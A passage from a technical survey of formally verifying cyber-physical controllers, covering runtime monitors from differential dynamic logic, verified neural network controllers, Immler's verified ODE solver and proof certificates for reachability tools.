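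To allow for rounding errors, the program calculates with intervals of 32-bit integers, so the check can be true, false or unknown. If the result isn't true, the program uses the fallback, which sets the speed to zero. A verified compiler, CakeML, translates the program into machine code. Bohrer and colleagues proved that these translations preserve safety, as long as the observed motion fits the model and the sensors and motors work as specified. They still had to trust a few components, including the arithmetic solvers that KeYmaera X calls.

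With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, the threshold εV is 5.5 cm. One test used a deliberately faulty controller that sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. If an obstacle moves towards the robot in a way the model doesn't allow, the program can detect the violation and raise an alarm, but it can no longer guarantee safety.

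### Restricting what a learner may try

A reinforcement learner can use the formula to check actions before choosing one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) introduced this method, called justified speculative control. The program removes every action that fails the check, and the learner chooses among the rest. Fulton and Platzer prove that if the environment behaves as modelled, every state the learner visits is safe, even during training.

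They tested this on a simple cruise control task with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states:

| Outcome | Restricted learner | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 |

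The restriction eliminated the crashes, as the theorem predicts, but the learner still drove poorly. Even with the restriction, it followed the lead car steadily from fewer than 4% of the starting states.

If the last observed movement doesn't fit the model, the program allows any action, because the proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer simulated this by giving each step a 5% chance of reducing the distance by 2 units. The restricted learner then had three to seven starting states that led to a crash, depending on how long it trained, while ordinary Q-learning had more than 10,000.

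A pessimistic model prevents such surprises but forbids many harmless actions. Feng and colleagues therefore prove the safety of an envelope that contains bounds on unknown quantities, such as how strongly a train's brakes respond. As measurements tighten the bounds, the envelope allows more actions. For example, a train at 20 m/s needs up to 400 m to stop if the lower bound on its braking is 0.5 m/s², but at most 250 m if the bound rises to 0.8 m/s². The dL proof covers all values of the bounds, so updating them while the program runs requires no new proof. But the measurements are noisy, so the overall guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

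### Verifying the network in advance

VerSAILLE applies the same formula to a neural network before deployment. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) explains the method with a simplified cruise control model in which the front car drives at constant speed.

Let p be the gap between the cars and v the rate at which it changes, so v is negative when the cars are getting closer. The network chooses a relative acceleration a between −B and B, which takes effect at once, and a = B is full braking. The loop invariant is

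2Bp > v².

It means that full braking would stop the cars from closing before the gap is gone. (The published version has ≥, but with equality the gap could shrink to exactly zero.)

Since p′ = v and v′ = a, the quantity 2Bp − v² changes at the rate 2v(B − a). As a is at most B, the quantity falls only while the cars are closing. Its lowest value in a cycle must therefore occur at the start, at the end, or at the moment when the gap stops shrinking and begins to grow. This gives the envelope two conditions:

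- At the end of the cycle, 2B(p + Tv + T²a/2) > (v + Ta)².
- If the gap stops shrinking during the cycle, its smallest value, p − v²/(2a), is positive.

Teuber and colleagues use B = 100 and T = 0.1. At p = 5 and v = −25, the invariant holds because 2Bp is 1,000, which is greater than v² = 625. With a = 0, the gap would shrink to 2.5 after one cycle. 2Bp would then be 500, which is less than 625, so the envelope excludes this action. The network has to choose an acceleration above about 21.6.

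The proof for a particular network then goes as follows:

1. KeYmaera X proves that the envelope preserves the invariant and that the invariant rules out a crash.
2. ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about the current state and the chosen action.
3. A network verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's action breaks the formula.
4. If no such state exists, the envelope allows every action the network takes from a state in the invariant. The next state is again in the invariant, and so on for ever.

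To make this argument a theorem of dL, Teuber and colleagues represent the network as a hybrid program with exactly the same outputs. They prove that the envelope allows everything this program does, so the envelope's safety proof also applies to the program.

The network verifier doesn't use the differential equation. For the simple car, it only has to prove that p > 0 implies p + T·N(p) > 0, where N(p) is the velocity that the network outputs. With the invariant, checking a single control decision is enough to cover unlimited time, so the undecidability proof of Schilling and Zimmermann doesn't apply. For ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, an algorithm can always decide whether the network satisfies the condition.

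### Curved conditions and Mosaic

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. The cruise control conditions contain squares and several combinations of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues developed a procedure called Mosaic to bridge this gap:

1. It encloses each curved boundary between straight pieces.
2. It divides the input space into regions that don't overlap, and writes one linear question for each.
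3. It passes each question to an existing verifier, which looks for inputs where the network may break the condition.
4. If the verifier finds one, Mosaic identifies the surrounding region in which every ReLU neuron stays on or stays off. The network is a linear formula there, so Mosaic substitutes that formula and checks the original curved condition with an exact solver.

The last step removes false alarms caused by the straight pieces. It takes little computation because the solver only handles the network's inputs, not all its neurons. Mosaic therefore finds every real violation and reports no false ones.

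Mosaic also avoids repeated work. For one of the aircraft networks below, a simple expansion of the conditions could produce up to 39 trillion combinations, while Mosaic needed about 19,000 questions.

### Results on cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise control networks by reinforcement learning, the larger with four layers of 64 ReLU neurons. Their tool, N³V, covered gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. The guarantee holds for as long as the state stays in this range, so it doesn't cover a car that falls more than 100 units behind.

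About 3% of the larger network's inputs led to unsafe actions, and some of them caused crashes in simulation. N³V listed all the unsafe regions, and the researchers retrained the network, starting about 13% of the runs in those regions. After two rounds, N³V proved the network safe except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over. The proof took 124 s.

Four closed-loop tools were also tested on a box containing 0.009% of the states. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR returned "unknown", and NNV took 711 s to prove safety for 0.1 s of driving. The comparison somewhat favours N³V, which started from an invariant that people had already found and proved, while the closed-loop tools had to analyse the motion themselves. Those tools have also improved since.

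The researchers then tried to give NNV the same advantage by having it check that no trajectory leaves the invariant. NNV can't represent the curved boundary, so they had to leave out a strip of states next to it, where a wrong action is most dangerous. With one choice of settings, NNV "verified" both the retrained network and the original unsafe one for part of the range.

Six general-purpose solvers were also run on the complete problem, with the whole network written as a formula. All of them returned "unknown", ran out of memory or exceeded the 12-hour limit.

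### Results on aircraft collision avoidance

The largest test used networks for the same task as the VerticalCAS benchmark. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope and an invariant for such systems in dL, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse them. The test covered intruders in level flight that were between 6 and 40 s away.

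| Previous advisory | Verdict | Time | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
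| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network outputs a climb advisory and then a descend advisory, and the aircraft nearly collide 6 s later. The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's check of the exact conditions, because the straight pieces alone produced false alarms. The two "safe" verdicts don't cover climbing or descending intruders, for which a partial search found counterexamples. The analysis also left out the advisory "clear of conflict".

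In another experiment, a network that steers an airship around obstacles in gusty wind completed 30,000 test steps without a crash. N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which were extremely rare in the random wind used for testing.

### What someone has to prove first

All three uses of ModelPlex require someone to first find and prove an envelope and an invariant. The proof fails if the invariant is too large, because some states in it have no safe action. An envelope that is too strict rejects harmless actions, so a safe network may fail the check. In the cruise control model, the invariant is as large as possible when the gap between the cars is shrinking, because outside it even full braking can't prevent a crash.

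One proof works for every network trained for the same plant, but it doesn't automatically carry over to a more detailed plant. For example, the invariant 2Bp > v² doesn't cover the braking lead car and delayed responses in the competition's cruise control benchmark. Prebet and colleagues completed a proof for a richer model of highway driving, in which the other car can change speed and the braking power can vary, and used it to find unsafe actions in two networks. Programs that search for envelopes and invariants exist, but a person using KeYmaera X still often has to supply the main idea.

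Ishii's work on Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars, shows the effort involved. The natural model of steering contains sines and cosines, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii therefore adapted an existing robot model that describes the target's position as seen from the car, and allowed any steering and speed values that meet certain conditions in place of the calculated ones. KeYmaera X could then prove that the car reaches its target within a stated accuracy.

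To connect this proof to the real program, Ishii wrote the monitoring conditions by hand and checked them against recorded simulations. In these runs, the car came within about 0.2 to 0.4 m of its target positions and 0.8 m/s of its target speeds. The theorem covers every run that meets the conditions, but the recordings show only that Autoware met them in the simulations Ishii ran.

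## Can the reachability program itself be proved correct?

KeYmaera X builds its proofs on a small kernel, whereas a flowpipe is only as reliable as the program that computed it. One remedy is to prove in a proof assistant that the program never omits a reachable state. Fabian Immler did this for a differential equation solver and used it to check part of a famous proof about chaos. His solver is slower than Flow* on most problems, though much of the difference comes from its simpler algorithm.

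### Bugs, rounding and tolerances

Immler (2015), in *Tool Presentation*, names signs, indices and rounding errors as details that programmers easily get wrong. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and Smale’s 14th Problem*, reports that Mahboubi and colleagues pointed out bugs in supposedly rigorous solvers, and that the first versions of the program used in the chaos proof also had bugs. The mathematics can also be wrong, as it was in the original theorem on shrink wrapping.

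Theorem provers can have bugs too. KeYmaera X's developers introduced one in 2026 when they moved its code to a new version of the Scala language. Geretti and colleagues explain that the proof for the traffic benchmark went through, but a final check found that the proved formula didn't match the original one. KeYmaera X therefore has no result for that benchmark, rather than a possibly wrong one.

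Rounding errors are usually far smaller than the other errors in an enclosure, but a strict proof has to cover them. The developers' statements differ between the 2018 competition report (Immler, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*) and the 2026 report.

| Tool | Developers' statement about rounding |
|---|---|
| Ariadne | controls rounding in all internal and external operations |
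| DynIbex | accounts for floating-point rounding and for the error of the integration method |
| Flow* | encloses real numbers in intervals that cover all rounding errors |
| JuliaReach | is numerically sound because it uses rigorous interval bounds |
| CORA | none in either report |

Flow*'s developers said in 2018 that they wanted to improve their estimates of rounding errors to make the tool more stable. CORA may account for rounding despite the lack of a statement about it, but a user who needs a strict proof would have to check.

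PRoTECT's barrier certificate for the coupled Van der Pol oscillators is valid only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷. If this tolerance allows the barrier to rise along a trajectory by up to 10⁻⁷ per unit of time, the barrier can rise by at most 7 × 10⁻⁷ over the benchmark's 7 units of time. The safety argument still works if the barrier is higher on the unsafe set than on the initial set by more than that. Someone has to check this gap before the result counts as a proof. No fixed gap would be enough over unlimited time, because the barrier could keep rising.

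Neural networks add another source of error. The analysis usually treats the network as a function on real numbers, but the controller's processor rounds products and sums. In single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. So a neuron's output can depend on the order in which the processor adds its weighted inputs.

The numbers in a trained controller are normally much smaller, and so are the errors. If a neuron adds 64 products between −1 and 1, the standard bound on the error is about 0.00024. An error this small hardly matters for an acceleration command, but a controller that picks the action with the highest score may pick a different action when two scores are almost equal. A verifier can cover these errors by widening its enclosure of the network's output by a proven bound.

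### How Immler's solver computes an enclosure

A proof assistant can't prove that a program encloses the solutions of a differential equation without a definition of those solutions. Immler, working with Johannes Hölzl and Christoph Traut, therefore formalised the theory first, which means writing it in a language whose proofs Isabelle can check. Their library defines the flow φ(x₀, t) and the interval of times for which it exists. It also includes the Poincaré map, which takes a point x to the place where its trajectory next crosses a chosen surface:

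P(x) = φ(x, τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the time of the crossing. The library contains formulas for the derivatives of both functions, which measure how strongly the outcome depends on the starting state.

The solver uses affine arithmetic, as DynIbex does (Immler, 2015, *Verified Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems*). Each quantity is a central value plus multiples of shared noise terms, so the solver's sets are zonotopes. For products and other nonlinear operations, the solver uses a linear approximation and adds a new noise term to cover the error.

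Noise terms also cover rounding errors. The solver stores each number as m·2ᵉ, where m and e are integers of any size, so it can multiply exactly before it rounds. For example, 5·2⁻³ times 7·2⁻² is exactly 35·2⁻⁵. A program that keeps four binary digits can round this to 36·2⁻⁵, store it as 9·2⁻³, and add a noise term of size 2⁻⁵ for the difference. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the processor's floating-point arithmetic, but Immler says this approach makes the solver slower by a large factor.

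The solver advances the state with a Runge-Kutta formula. One version averages the slope at the start of the step and the slope at the end of a straight-line guess:

x₁ = x₀ + (h/2)·(F(x₀) + F(x₀ + hF(x₀))).

For the earlier example x′ = 1 + x², with x₀ = 0.5 and a step h of 0.1, the slopes are 1.25 and about 1.391. The formula gives 0.63203, and the exact solution is 0.63204.

The error bound is proportional to h³. Computing it requires a region that contains the solution during the whole step, which the solver finds with a coarse version of the Picard test. A set X passes if x₀ + [0, h]·F(X) lies inside X. The interval [0.5, 0.7] passes, because F lies between 1.25 and 1.49 there and the result is [0.5, 0.649]. The solution therefore exists for the whole step and stays in [0.5, 0.649]. The error formula then gives a final state between 0.6319 and 0.6324. If the test keeps failing, the solver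 halves the step.

When a zonotope becomes too wide, the solver splits it. It can also intersect the flowpipe with a plane that the trajectories cross and continue from the intersection, which has one fewer dimension. Immler also proved this intersection algorithm correct.

### From the proof to a running program

Immler proved the final program correct by refinement rather than line by line. He first wrote the algorithm in terms of abstract sets, with instructions such as "choose any set that contains F(X)", and proved that every possible choice leads to a valid enclosure. He then showed that the operations on affine forms always produce one of the permitted choices. A framework by Peter Lammich automatically derives most of the concrete program and the proof linking it to the abstract version.

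Refinement keeps heuristics out of the proof. For example, the rule that picks the next step size may return any number, because the solver tests each step before using it. A bad rule can waste time or lead to wide enclosures, but it can't make the result unsound.

The main theorem about the solver is this:

If the solver returns the set X for the initial set X₀ and time T, then for every x₀ in X₀, the solution exists up to time T and φ(x₀, T) ∈ X.

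Another theorem covers the times in between. It states that every trajectory from the initial set reaches the returned set and stays inside the computed flowpipe until then. Neither theorem limits the width of the enclosure.

Isabelle's code generator translates the verified functions into Standard ML code. Immler notes that users have to trust this translation. They also have to trust the compiler, the processor, Isabelle's kernel and the definitions in the theorem. VeriPhy, which turned a KeYmaera X proof into a robot controller, removed the compiler from this list by using a verified one.

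### Checking the proof that the Lorenz attractor is chaotic

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simplified model of the atmosphere:

x′ = −σx + σy, y′ = −xz + ρx − y, z′ = xy − βz.

Edward Lorenz observed that tiny changes in the starting state of his equations led to very different behaviour later. But nobody could prove that the equations were chaotic, and in 1998 Stephen Smale put the question on his list of mathematical problems for the 21st century. Warwick Tucker solved it with the help of a computer program.

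Tucker studied where trajectories cross a square in the plane z = 27. His program established two facts about a region N of that square:

- Every trajectory that starts in N returns to N, apart from those that approach the origin and never return.
- Each point of N has a cone of directions in which nearby trajectories separate. The Poincaré map's derivative sends every such cone into the cone at the point of return and stretches its vectors by at least a stated factor.

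Immler used Tucker's output to prepare a list of 400 rectangles that cover half of N. The other half is its mirror image. For each rectangle, the verified solver enclosed the trajectories and their derivatives until they returned to the plane, and checked both facts.

Trajectories close to the ones that never return can stay near the origin for arbitrarily long, so step-by-step integration fails there. Tucker had analysed a cube with sides of 0.2 around the origin using explicit formulas, in an analysis that fills more than half of his thesis. Immler didn't formalise this analysis, so his theorem assumes its bounds. He also didn't formalise the final argument from the two facts to chaos. Isabelle has therefore checked the part that Tucker's program computed, and people still have to check the rest.

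The verified solver took 6 hours 33 minutes on a machine with 22 cores, or about 132 hours of processor time. Tucker's C++ program took 30 hours 24 minutes on a laptop. The verified solver therefore used less than five times as much processor time, though the machines and algorithms differ.

An earlier version of the solver needed about 7,000 processor hours to enclose the attractor, without derivatives or cones. The new version can do that in about three hours, mainly because it splits less often and uses fewer intermediate planes. Better choices within a verified algorithm can therefore affect running time far more than the overhead of verification does.

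### The verified solver against Flow*

In 2018 Immler's solver and Flow* entered the same competition for nonlinear systems. Immler and colleagues report these times:

| Problem | Verified solver | Flow* |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Laub-Loomis, W = 0.01 | 10 s | 4.5 s |
| Laub-Loomis, W = 0.1 | no result | 12.7 s |
| Quadrotor | 30 s | 5.9 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 395 s | 18.7 s |

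The verified solver took between one and 21 times as long as the other tool on the problems both solved. The tools ran on different computers, though the two processors scored within about 10% of each other on a standard single-core benchmark.

The largest gap was on the rendezvous problem, which was easier than the 2026 version because the spacecraft could abort only at 120 minutes. The verified solver had no automatic support for hybrid systems, so its user calculated each mode separately and started the next from a box enclosing the states at the switch. The theorems cover each calculation, but not the manual joining.

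The verified solver has no result for the larger Laub-Loomis set because it represents sets as zonotopes. Zonotopes can't curve to follow the system's motion as Flow*'s Taylor models can, so the solver would have had to split the set many times. An unverified tool that used only zonotopes and splitting would have the same difficulty.

Immler also ran the verified solver and Flow* on the same laptop. On an oil-reservoir model with two variables, the verified solver took 54 s to reach a final enclosure width of 0.05 and 417 s to reach 0.005, while Flow* took 7.3 s and 8.4 s. The verified solver's low-order Runge-Kutta method needs many more steps to keep the error small, while Flow* can use higher-order polynomials. On the chaotic Lorenz system, where both tools had to cover a small range of starting states, the verified solver took at most about twice as long as Flow* and produced narrower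 enclosures in most runs.

The slowdown in these comparisons reflects both verification and the use of a simpler algorithm. Immler chose affine arithmetic and a low-order method partly because they were easier to formalise. The times therefore show what a verified solver could do in 2018, and a verified program using Flow*'s algorithm might come much closer to Flow*'s speed.

### Taylor models in Coq

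Proof assistants can handle high-order methods too. Brisebarre and colleagues formalised Taylor models in the proof assistant Coq in 2012, and Mahboubi and colleagues later used Coq to prove bounds on integrals. Immler encoded the same integrals as differential equations and compared his times with the published ones. For the integral of 1/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1, which equals π/4, the results were:

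| Permitted error | Coq | Verified solver in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.3 s | 1.4 s |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.6 s | 52 s |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.9 s | – |

Both programs give formally verified bounds, so verification can't explain the gap. But integrals are easier to bound than closed loops, because the function to be integrated is known in advance. In a differential equation, an error in the state also affects how the state changes afterward.

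Makarov and Spitters implemented Picard iteration in Coq to solve differential equations, but Immler notes that their bounds cover only fairly short times. Traut formalised Taylor models in Isabelle. Immler designed his solver so that someone could replace its zonotopes with Taylor models without redoing the whole proof.

### Isabelle frameworks for hybrid systems

Other researchers use the same Isabelle library for proofs that need no numerical enclosure. *IsaVODEs* (Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework in which users describe a hybrid system as a program, much as in differential dynamic logic, and then reason about it with either an exact solution or an invariant.

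For the first approach, Mathematica or SageMath can suggest a solution. Isabelle checks that it satisfies the equations and that no other solution exists, so a mistake in the suggestion can't produce a false theorem. One example is a simplified rocket with fuel m, speed v and height y:

m′ = −k, v′ = m, y′ = v.

If the rocket starts at rest on the ground with fuel m₀, its height after time t is m₀t²/2 − kt³/6. Isabelle confirms the solution automatically, but proving that the height never exceeds 2m₀³/(3k²) takes several dozen more lines.

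In an example of the invariant approach, an aircraft with speed vₒ must avoid an intruder with speed vᵢ. The intruder's position relative to the aircraft is (x, y), and its relative heading is θ. While the aircraft flies straight, the equations are

x′ = vᵢ cos θ − vₒ, y′ = vᵢ sin θ, θ′ = 0.

The controller may choose to fly straight only if

vᵢ sin θ · x − (vᵢ cos θ − vₒ) · y > vₒ + vᵢ.

The left-hand side doesn't change during straight flight, because the contributions of x′ and y′ cancel. At a collision, x and y would both be zero, so the left-hand side would be zero. But it started above vₒ + vᵢ, which is positive, so no collision can happen. A similar condition covers turning. The proof holds for all positive speeds and any number of control cycles.

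The theorem defines a collision as both aircraft being at exactly the same point, and it doesn't cover states in which neither condition allows the controller to act. These are weaknesses in the requirement itself, so proving the formulas correct doesn't fix them.

IsaVODEs and KeYmaera X prove similar claims but rely on different components. KeYmaera X accepts answers about real arithmetic from external solvers, while in IsaVODEs, Huerta y Munive and colleagues require Isabelle to check every external result. This removes the need to trust those solvers, but when an arithmetic problem is too hard for the automatic methods, users must prove it themselves or leave it as an assumption.

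Similar work exists in the proof assistants Coq and PVS. Huerta y Munive and colleagues praise the large mathematical library of Lean, another proof assistant, but their review of related work describes no hybrid-systems verifier built in Lean.

### Is the proof too expensive?

Hellwig and colleagues argued in 2025 that proving optimised tools correct takes too much effort. Immler's project, for example, has about 51,000 lines of definitions and proofs for a generated solver with 12,000 lines of code. Only about 3,000 of those 51,000 lines are specific to the Lorenz equations, so later projects can reuse the rest. But anyone who changes the algorithm must also change its proof, which slows experiments.

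AI has since made such proofs much less work to write. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

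One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A reachability program could be free of memory errors and still have a wrong sign in its error bound. To prove the program sound, an AI model would have to connect its code, including the rounding, set operations and treatment of guards, to the theory of differential equations. Isabelle already contains much of that theory. The kernel would reject a faulty proof, whoever wrote it, but people would still need to check that the theorem states what they want.

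The objection that such a proof takes too much work is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, although a verified version of Flow* or a comparable tool would be the real test. A proof about the code also has to be updated when the code changes. The 2026 reorganisation of JuliaReach's Taylor model libraries would have forced extensive changes to any proof about the old code. A verified checker for the tool's output could stay the same as long as the output format did not change.

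## Can a proof assistant check the output of an unverified tool?

A proof assistant can check a tool's answer without checking the tool, as long as the tool also supplies data from which the answer follows by a short calculation. Such data is a certificate. Suppose a solver reports that no numbers x and y satisfy

x + y ≥ 2, x ≤ 0.5, y ≤ 1.

The certificate can be the instruction to add the last two inequalities. The sum is x + y ≤ 1.5, which contradicts the first. The checker only has to multiply and add, however long the solver searched. Marabou, a neural network verifier, produces certificates of this kind. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a checker for them that is proved correct in the theorem prover Imandra.

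The hardware model checking competition, in which tools verify digital circuits, has made certificates mandatory. According to *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (2025), checking the certificates took little extra time, and the winner outperformed the best earlier tool that did not produce them. Geretti and colleagues explain that the 2026 competition for nonlinear systems relied on independent evaluators who repeated the runs. A repeated run confirms that the tool gives the reported answer, but it also repeats any bug in the tool.

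*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to controllers. A fast numerical program of the kind found in CORA searches for a set of states in which a controller can keep the plant, and KeYmaera X is meant to check that the set has this property.

### A set to which the plant always returns

Let the plant obey x′ = f(x, u), with the command u held constant for a control step of length δ. The permitted states form a set X and the permitted commands a set U, and E is a control envelope. A set S is a robust control invariant set if E allows at least one command in every state of S, and if the following holds for every state in S and every command that E allows there:

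- At the end of the control step, the state is in S again.
- Throughout the control step, the state is in X.
- The command is in U.

The state may leave S during the step. For example, a mass with position x₁ and velocity x₂ follows x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u. It is at 0.9 m and moving outwards at 0.05 m/s when the controller sets u = −1 for 0.1 s. The mass reaches 0.90125 m halfway through the step and returns to 0.9 m at the end. If S ends at 0.9 m, the mass is outside S between the start and end of the step, but this is harmless if the permitted positions extend to 1 m.

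A plant that starts in S is safe for one control step and ends it in S, so by induction it is safe forever. The reachability program therefore has to cover only one control step, but it has to start from all of S, which is usually much larger than a benchmark's initial set.

To find S, Hellwig and colleagues use an earlier method by Schäfer, Gruber and Althoff. It represents S and the reachable sets as zonotopes, writes the three conditions as constraints, and searches for the S with the largest volume. The result is in floating-point numbers, which the program converts to nearby fractions before the proof begins. This changes the set slightly, so the proof has to be about the converted set.

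### The induction in dL

In differential dynamic logic, E becomes a formula E(x, u), and the plant is the program

plant: {x′ = f(x, u), t′ = 1 & t ≤ δ}.

Hellwig and colleagues derive a rule that reduces safety for unlimited time to two formulas about a single control step:

- E(x, u) ∧ t = 0 → [plant] X(x)
- E(x, u) ∧ t = 0 → [plant] (t = δ → ∃u E(x, u))

According to the second formula, the controller has an allowed command again when the step ends.

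The loop invariant is that, from the present state, the plant stays in X until the current step ends and is then in S. S itself can't be the invariant because a differential equation in dL may stop at any moment, and the state can be outside S in the middle of a step, as with the braking mass. While the clock is below δ, the invariant remains true because the plant is still on the same trajectory. When the clock reaches δ, the controller picks a new command from E, and the two formulas establish the invariant for the next step.

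The rule has a trap for the user. The model begins by choosing a command and testing whether E allows it. For a starting state outside S, no command passes the test, so the program has no runs, and a claim about all of its runs is trivially true. A user therefore has to prove separately that the initial set lies inside S. (The published program only tests whether the command is allowed in some state, but the published proof uses the test for the current state.)

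### A Taylor model as a formula

The two formulas still contain a differential equation, and Hellwig and colleagues enclose its solutions in a Taylor model. They write each starting state as h(λ), where every component of λ lies between −1 and 1. The Taylor model with polynomial p is then the formula

a(t) ≤ x − p(t, λ) ≤ b(t).

The remainder runs from a(t) to b(t) and may widen during the step, which makes the formula a description of a tube around the polynomial. To prove that the solution stays in the tube, KeYmaera X compares rates of change:

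a′(t) < f(x) − ∂p/∂t < b′(t).

The middle expression is the rate at which the state drifts away from the polynomial. To escape through the upper edge, the state would have to reach it and drift at least as fast as the edge moves, which the inequality rules out. The same argument applies to the lower edge. In principle, a comparison at the edges would be enough. The published rule requires it everywhere in the tube, which is stricter but easy to check with interval arithmetic.

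The earlier example x′ = 1 + x², with x₀ between 0 and 0.5 and t up to 0.1, shows how this works. The polynomial was p = x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3. Suppose someone proposes the bounds a(t) = −0.001t and b(t) = 0.05t. Inside this tube, the error e = x − p lies between −0.0001 and 0.005. The drift 1 + (p + e)² − ∂p/∂t has three parts:

- The terms of p² that ∂p/∂t doesn't cancel lie between 0 and 0.0374.
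- The product 2pe lies between −0.0002 and 0.0064.
- The square e² lies between 0 and 0.00003.

The drift is therefore between −0.0002 and 0.044. The lower edge moves at −0.001 and the upper edge at 0.05, so the comparison succeeds. At t = 0.1 the remainder is [−0.0001, 0.005], close to the [0, 0.0043] that repeated Picard steps gave. As with Flow*'s containment test, it doesn't matter where the proposed bounds came from.

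KeYmaera X can also construct such Taylor models itself, using code by Fabian Immler. The documentation of KeYmaera X's *object TaylorModelArith* describes a data structure that stores each Taylor model with a proof that the enclosed expression equals the polynomial plus an error within the interval. When KeYmaera X adds or multiplies two models, it also produces the proof for the result. For a given differential equation and order, it proves general lemmas and then fills in the numbers for each time step.

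KeYmaera X takes the set S from the unverified program and recalculates the plant's motion over one control step, with proofs. It doesn't check a flowpipe that CORA computed.

### From a polynomial to a zonotope

To show that the plant returns to S, the proof has to compare a Taylor model with a zonotope. Hellwig and colleagues first enclose the Taylor model at time δ in another zonotope. The model's linear terms in λ become generators. Interval arithmetic bounds the higher-degree terms by intervals, which become further generators, as does the remainder. The proof then has to show that the original zonotope contains the new one.

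To check that the system stays in the permitted set X, they build one zonotope that covers the entire control step, with elapsed time as an additional generator. If X is a box, this check is easy. In each coordinate, the zonotope extends from its centre by the sum of the absolute values of its generators' entries, and the proof compares the resulting bounds with the box's limits. More generally, *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) explains that containment in a polytope is easy to decide when inequalities describe the outer polytope, because a program can test one face at a time.

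However, S is a zonotope described by generators, and listing its faces can take a lot of computation. With 20 generators in six dimensions, it can have 31,008 faces. KeYmaera X could instead pass the whole containment formula to its general procedure for real arithmetic, but control envelopes usually have 10 to 20 generators, and Hellwig and colleagues call the computation that procedure requires prohibitive.

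### A witness for containment

They use a certificate from Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*. Let the inner zonotope consist of the points c + Gλ and the outer one of the points b + Hμ, where all components of λ and μ lie between −1 and 1. The columns of G and H are the generators. A witness is a matrix Γ and a vector β with

HΓ = G, Hβ = b − c, ‖(Γ, β)‖ ≤ 1.

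Here (Γ, β) is the matrix Γ with β added as a last column, and ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Substituting the two equations gives

c + Gλ = b + H(Γλ − β).

The limit on the row sums keeps every component of Γλ − β between −1 and 1, so each point of the inner zonotope is also in the outer one.

For example, let the outer zonotope have its centre at the origin and the generators (3, 0) and (1, 1). It is a parallelogram with corners at (4, 1), (−2, 1), (−4, −1) and (2, −1). The inner zonotope has its centre at (0.6, 0) and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), so it is a box from −0.4 to 1.6 horizontally and from −0.5 to 0.5 vertically. A witness is:

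| | First column of Γ | Second column of Γ | β | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first inner generator, (1, 0), is 1/3 of (3, 0). The second, (0, 0.5), is −1/6 of (3, 0) plus half of (1, 1). The centres differ by (−0.6, 0), which is −0.2 times (3, 0). Both row sums are at most 1, so the parallelogram contains the box.

A linear programming solver can find a witness quickly. If both zonotopes have 20 generators, the witness is 420 numbers, and checking it takes little more than a matrix multiplication.

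A witness proves containment, but Sadraddini and Tedrake give only sufficient conditions for containment, so the verdict is "unknown" if the solver finds no witness. They cite a proof by Kellner that the containment problem is NP-complete for projections of polytopes in general, a class that includes zonotopes (projections of cubes).

### Allowing for rounding

A floating-point solver might return 0.333 and −0.167 instead of 1/3 and −1/6. The first row of HΓ would then be (0.999, −0.001) instead of (1, 0), and the exact check would fail. Solving the linear program in exact fractions avoids this but takes orders of magnitude longer.

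Hellwig and colleagues therefore prove a relaxed rule. It uses a matrix H⁺ that reverses H, in the sense that HH⁺ is the identity matrix I, and it allows a mismatch ε:

- HH⁺ = I
- Hβ = b − c
- ‖HΓ − G‖ ≤ ε
- ‖(Γ, β)‖ ≤ 1 − ε‖H⁺‖

In the example, the mismatch in the first row adds up to 0.002. The rows of H⁺ are (1/3, −1/3) and (0, 1), so ‖H⁺‖ is 1 and the row sums may be at most 0.998. The largest row sum of the rounded witness is 0.7, well below that limit.

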